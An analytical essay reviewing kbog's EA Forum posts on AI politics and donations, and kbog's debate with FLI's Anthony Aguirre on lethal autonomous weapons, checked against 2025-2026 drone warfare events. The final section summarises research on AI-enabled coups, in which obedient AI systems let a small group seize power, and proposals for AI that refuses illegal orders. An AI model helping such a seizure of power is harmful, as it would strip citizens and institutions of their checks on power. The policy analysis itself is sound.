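Several people in the thread about Yang doubted that political interest in AI would help at all. One wrote that "mostly nobody knows what to do", and cited an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Kalil, a former White House science official. The commenter concluded from it that a president who cares about a subject achieves little unless someone brings concrete projects, because the executive branch will not invent them. The commenter added that even the philosopher Nick Bostrom was still working out the basic concepts, and that his one explicit policy paper recommended no policies. In the commenter's view, a president who felt a need to "do something", especially after promising it to a major funder, would probably do harm.

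One commenter argued that governments should hardly think about powerful AI for decades, until the great powers were close to deploying it. The commenter reasoned that since governments could do little that was useful, almost anything they did would be harmful. This goes too far, because governments can know of some harmless policies, such as hiring people who understand the technology, without knowing the best one. The commenter did say that evidence that governments could already do something concrete and helpful would change the conclusion.

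Yang's supporters in the thread mostly had no particular plan in mind and wanted a president who was open to the subject. kbog thought this was too speculative a test of judgement. Taking AI risk seriously might identify careful thinkers in effective altruism circles, but among the wider public many unexceptional people worried about AI and many exceptional people did not. kbog asked why AI should be a better test than healthcare or immigration.

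Another worry was that AI safety would become a partisan issue, particularly if voters connected it with Yang's claim that automation was already destroying jobs. Someone, probably kbog, replied that this was unlikely, because a president would mostly issue guidance to a few agencies and Yang had put little emphasis on AI risk in his campaign. They also argued that partisan support can be useful, since a majority can pass major policy and a minority can still win smaller steps, while a bipartisan idea is "more likely to be ignored". They gave abortion and the environment as examples of causes that philanthropy continues to advance despite party divisions. But new administrations often undo the last one's work on these issues, which would be a serious drawback for any AI policy that has to last for decades. They fairly pointed out, though, that Yang also wanted a second person to authorise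 any nuclear strike, and that hardly anyone would oppose that proposal for fear of making it partisan.

The most ambitious proposal in the thread was a treaty to ban research into AGI. Its supporter wanted the president to start immediately by inviting leading researchers to the White House to talk with Stuart Russell and others, because few people were aiming at AGI yet and a consensus to stop is easier to build while a field is small. The supporter believed that scientists had agreed not to edit human genes well before it was possible. Another reply, again probably kbog's since it repeats an argument from the 2017 post, opposed the ban. It argued that earlier AGI could well be better despite the risk, that such restrictions are hard to reverse, and that AGI research is hard to define, since some people are arguably doing it already. It also doubted that presidents can sway scientists, because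 two of them had tried to counter mainstream views on climate change without changing climate scientists' minds at all.

Anyone drafting the treaty would have to solve the problem of definition. The argument about reversal should persuade only people who already expect AGI to be good, since those who expect a disaster would prefer a ban that is hard to lift. The supporter's point about timing still looks right, because several of the largest AI companies now pursue AGI openly and a ban would face far more opposition than it would have in 2019.

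In 2020 kbog moved from scoring candidates to writing about general policy. A draft in March, *An Effective Altruist "Civic Handbook" for the USA*, covered issues with strong evidence and expert agreement. By kbog's own account, AI policy could hardly have met that standard. In December, *American policy platform for total welfare* (kbog, 2020) announced a set of recommendations for the US government that drew on the old scoring reports. kbog did not say in the announcement what the platform recommended on AI. The most specific AI measure in kbog's forum posts is still the rule in *On AI Weapons* that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people.

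Some readers worried more about the projects' use of the effective altruism name than about their content. Under the second release, a commenter warned that effective altruism would lose much of its potential if people associated it with one party. kbog answered that politics should be "just another question to answer", and that GiveWell, which recommends charities, does not keep repeating that effective altruists may disagree about poverty. But kbog did add an "EA Lite" profile in *Candidate Scoring System, Third Release* (2019), for people who wanted to judge candidates only on the movement's common issues. Responding to the platform, Jonas Vollmer also thought the name could discourage others from trying similar projects, cause the whole movement to be blamed for any mistakes, and put off readers who might have liked the policies. This last point matters a good deal for AI, since any serious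 policy would need support from people with no interest in effective altruism.

### Where to give

kbog's advice to donors appears in the same reply about Yang. For anyone "super focused" on AI, it would "definitely be better" to pay for AI research, presumably research on safety, or for a direct effort to make the government consider the issue, "if such an effort exists". That is a confident judgement about campaign donations and a vague one about the alternatives. The reply names no organisation, and kbog does not appear to have published a comparison of AI safety charities.

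Another comment in the thread casts some doubt on the first alternative. The commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, had largely been unable to spend even 5 percent of its $10 billion, so "more funding will not help". This was an argument against political action, but it also applies to research. If a large funder has already offered the good research groups all the money they can use, a small donor adds little. However, a large funder can overlook small groups, or decline to support them for reasons that other donors do not share.

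Donors at the time could get advice on particular organisations from Larks, who wrote annual reviews of AI safety research and charities for the forum. In one review, Larks described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a long-shot bet on its own view of the problem, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did more mainstream work. Larks singled out the former for how much it produced on about a tenth of the latter's budget. Having failed "to reduce charity selection to a science", Larks weighed each organisation's output against its resources and donated accordingly.

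This is far more useful to a donor than kbog's one sentence, but it doesn't quite measure the value of a marginal donation. An organisation can produce a great deal per dollar and still have no good use for more money. Larks's method works best when a group's past productivity is a reasonable guide to what it would do with more money, which is more likely for a small group than for one that already has all the staff it can manage.

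kbog also doubted that direct work was always the best way to reduce existential risk. In a comment on the idea that all resources should go to preventing it, kbog wrote that if direct work proved ineffective, indirect steps such as "creating a more thoughtful and tolerant culture" could do more. The comment gives no way to tell when direct work has failed, so it is of little help in choosing a charity.

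In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed many of the AI safety organisations seeking donations that year. Mowshowitz urged people with large sums to do their own research, and told small donors to put in only as much effort as the decision was worth. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* argues that political advocacy is badly short of funds and research is not. Most of the research is done by charities whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax, but US law strictly limits how much such charities can lobby. The post therefore advises donors to give up the deduction and fund groups that can lobby freely. kbog had mentioned both research and lobbying without choosing between them, and was unsure in 2019 whether any lobbying effort existed.

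*You/EA should care about US politics/elections* contradicts kbog's advice on campaigns by telling Americans who care about AI safety to give to Alex Bores or Scott Wiener, two state legislators running for Congress. It adds that every political organisation the author had consulted would put the next dollar into candidates or other partisan work, though such organisations are hardly neutral. kbog's main objection to backing Yang over AI was that nobody had a policy for a president to adopt. That objection is much weaker against Bores and Wiener, who had both already sponsored AI safety bills. The objection to choosing a politician on one issue still partly applies, since members of Congress vote on everything. But they also specialise, and one who leads on a neglected issue may change more there than by casting one vote among hundreds on the budget or healthcare. Neglectedness therefore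 matters more in choosing a legislator than kbog thought it did in choosing a president.

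## The Future of Life Institute's reply and the test of events

FLI, whose 2017 letter had prompted kbog's first post, made its own case to effective altruists in November 2020, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020). Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, had gathered that many effective altruists doubted whether autonomous weapons mattered much, but he had not seen the argument for this view "in any detail or in writing". The EA Forum lists his post with 101 points, more than either of kbog's.

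Another forum user soon pointed Aguirre to kbog's two posts. Aguirre replied that FLI's conclusions and emphases were quite different from kbog's. FLI gave more weight to autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction and to the danger of war between great powers, and it believed that stigma had to come before any international agreement. kbog then answered Aguirre's post almost point by point, and the two debated it in the comments.

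### Which weapons, and how destructive

Aguirre left out cyberweapons and software that helps people choose targets, and sorted the remaining weapons by what they attack. Those that kill people worried him most, and FLI wanted to prohibit them. Weapons aimed at crewed vehicles and military installations worried him less, because their targets are more likely to be lawful. The third group was weapons aimed at other unmanned weapons. Aguirre knew of nobody who wanted to ban automated defenses on ships, though a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence. These distinctions somewhat weaken kbog's 2019 review, because its only worked example of accidents is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that FLI had no wish to ban.

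Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others without an army or similar organisation. Guns and tanks do not qualify, because the number of deaths grows roughly in line with the number of people fighting. Tiny armed drones that find their own victims would qualify. FLI had imagined such drones in a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and Aguirre thought they might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. That is within the price range of a single nuclear warhead, which also takes billions to develop. The drones would also leave a city standing and could pick out people by face, clothing or ethnic group. Aguirre expected this to make mass killing more tempting, since the killers could tell themselves that the victims deserved it.

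kbog's reply was mostly about engineering. Drones at that price had a range of about 100 metres, and those that could fly a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one place would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. By then phones would have spread the alarm, and most people would be in buildings or vehicles anyway. kbog also thought that no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines, and pointed out that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing them. Aguirre called this scenario highly speculative and cited Turkey's Kargu drones as evidence that such weapons were fairly easy to build. But he agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand victims, small states were a far greater danger than terrorists.

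Aguirre's own figures partly support kbog. He suggested that the drones needed to kill 100,000 people could fit in a 40-foot shipping container. At a 50 percent success rate, that means 200,000 drones, each with about a third of a litre of space, which leaves little room for a battery. kbog's objections are fairly convincing for a surprise attack by terrorists, but they matter much less if a government already controls the streets and can spread the killing over days.

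### Escalation

Aguirre also feared that autonomous weapons would encourage assassination and make states more willing to strike one another. He conceded in a note that small drones flown by people would have much the same effect for the United States. kbog had made this point about remote control in 2017.

He was most worried about accidental war. An army wants to know in advance what its own weapons will do, but once autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy can exploit anything predictable about them. Each side therefore has a reason to make its machines faster and more flexible. The machines may then react to each other in ways that nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to stop. This strengthens the "flash war" objection from the 2017 thread, because it explains why careful testing may not solve the problem.

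Aguirre considered a war in which N soldiers would die, with a probability p of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills M people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves the N soldiers but raises the probability to q. The expected deaths are N + pM with soldiers and qM with machines. Aguirre mistakenly gave the difference as (q − p)(M − N) instead of (q − p)M − N, but the corrected formula still supports his conclusion. Machines increase expected deaths if they raise the probability of a nuclear exchange by more than N/M, which is one in 80,000 for 50,000 soldier deaths and 4 billion nuclear deaths.

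He also cited estimates that the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 percent, and that such a war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people. Raising that chance by a tenth of its value would cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths in expectation. kbog replied that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. kbog admitted that raising the risk of nuclear war by a tenth would outweigh this, but thought it too pessimistic to assume such an increase.

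Rejecting that figure is not enough to defend kbog's position. kbog suggested middle values of 10 percent for the chance of nuclear war and 4 billion for the deaths it would cause, which gives 400 million expected deaths. On those numbers, LAWs would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10 percent to about 10.02 percent. Even with the lowest estimates, a relative increase of 13 percent in that chance would be enough.

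kbog did come to accept that the risk of nuclear escalation was "much more important than some of these direct impacts". This is a large concession, because most of the arithmetic in the earlier posts was about those direct impacts. But kbog still disputed the direction of the effect, arguing that incidents are less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start. If that is right, Aguirre's calculation turns into a strong argument for LAWs. The disagreement comes down to whether they make nuclear war slightly more likely or slightly less, and neither side had evidence that could settle it.

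### Practice for governing AGI

Aguirre also argued that rules for autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI, because both involve racing, secrecy, national governments and systems that people may fail to control. In both, the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. He doubted that states could quickly create the necessary institutions when AGI arrived, and existing AI governance bodies tended to avoid military questions. Since autonomous weapons were unpopular and few companies yet profited from them, he saw rules on them as the easiest available "win" for cooperation between military powers.

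kbog liked the idea of practice but thought that a total ban would throw the opportunity away: "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI". What the world needed to learn, in kbog's view, was how to develop such systems safely. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones. He was more interested in whether rival states could agree on which decisions to leave to machines, and enforce the agreement. Practice of that kind is compatible with a ban on small anti-personnel weapons, so kbog's objection does not count for much against what FLI actually proposed.

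kbog had a better point in asking what the Ottawa Treaty against landmines had taught anyone about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre preferred the comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention and believed that it had taught the world something, but did not explain what. kbog also warned that AI weapons looked like an easy subject for agreement only for the moment, and that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

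kbog objected that stigmatizing LAWs among the English-speaking public before there was a treaty amounted to giving them up unilaterally. Aguirre thought it strange to expect states to agree not to do something nobody would call wrong. He added that American policy already largely ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the United States argued against a treaty that would also bind its rivals. That should have been an argument for a treaty to someone who feared one-sided restraint, as kbog did. kbog partly conceded, explaining that the worry was mainly about telling people not to build the weapons before any agreement existed.

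They also disagreed about the burden of proof. kbog wanted critics to show that weapon designers would get the moral questions wrong, whereas Aguirre thought that anyone creating a new system for killing should first show that it complied with international law. A reader of the copy on LessWrong, a related forum, demanded proof from FLI instead, because it had not shown that further legislation would work and do more good than harm. Aguirre and this reader may both be right, since a weapon's legality and the benefits of a law against it can both be unproven.

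### kbog's claims and the events of 2025 and 2026

In 2017 kbog expected military automation to be slow, and the war in Ukraine counts against this. Both sides now use drones that recognise targets and guide themselves to them, according to McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with a small, commercially sold Nvidia computer in place of an antenna hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. This was Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Such weapons are still the exception. A former Ukrainian defense minister estimates in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, that drones of all kinds make 95 percent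 of battlefield strikes, but pilots still flew most drones in June, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). kbog's narrower forecast, that nobody would soon automate the command of a whole theater of war, has held up so far, since Ukraine's command software is meant to make recommendations to human commanders. It may not hold for long. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. kbog had judged the pace of automation partly by the crews of tanks and destroyers since 1945, when the great powers did not fight each other directly, and automation has moved much faster in a long war for survival.

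kbog also argued that armies would adopt only weapons able to tell friends from enemies, that such weapons could recognise civilians too, and that commanders would answer for mistakes. The Zaporizhzhia strike counts against the part about civilians. The drone's makers had probably programmed it to look for propane tanks, and in a city held by the enemy it had no friendly troops to avoid, so the attacker could do without the ability that kbog thought every army would demand. FLI's proposed ban might not have covered this drone either, since it was apparently not designed to attack people. The 2026 war on Iran is harder to interpret. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials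 blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven is a decision-support system, so Minab does not directly test a claim about LAWs. If the officials are right, though, it weakens kbog's hope that people would stop trusting machines too much once they were used to them, because American forces had known Maven for years. Nor does the case settle whether commanders will be held to account. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

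The evidence mostly supports kbog's claim that arms control fails when a weapon matters to national security. The UN talks ended in December 2021 without agreement on a ban, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) recounts, and they have not produced a treaty since. But the talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that most others want, and their failure does not prove that every such treaty is hopeless. At the machine learning conference ICML, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues gave the same reason as kbog: autonomous weapons are too useful for a ban to win support, and the weapons that states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They recommended limits on use and autonomy instead. The United States and China have moved a little in that direction. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said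 they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's report on the talks found no written statement that included this. China's account, which Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version specifies whether a person must approve each strike, which was the difficulty kbog had raised in 2017. Aguirre could still answer that a treaty would have been easier in 2020, before drones had become so important in Ukraine. kbog's warning about battlefield utility implies the same thing, which makes the delay look more harmful than kbog's posts suggested.

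In 2019 kbog called control of LAWs in a domestic power struggle both more important and more neglected than accidents. Later research supports the claim about importance. Aguirre's post is an example of the neglect, since it has only a sentence or so on state violence against citizens and calls the effect on stability "unclear". One commenter objected that lasting worldwide totalitarianism might be about as likely as some of the catastrophes the movement usually worries about. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials it would once have needed. LawAI, in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, applies the same reasoning to the whole executive branch of the US government. An AI built to obey without question would not fear prosecution or have a crisis of conscience,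 and a single system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies. LawAI wants Congress to approve each AI system before the government uses it for purposes such as criminal investigation or domestic military deployment. The approval would list the changes officials could make later, and those who willfully broke the rules would face criminal penalties, as would their suppliers. This improves on kbog's rule that weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, because it also restricts who may rewrite the software. It would still do little against a leader whose followers expected the coup to succeed and the courts to lose their power. The subject has become less neglected since kbog wrote. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge for LawAI's first workshop on AI that refuses illegal orders.
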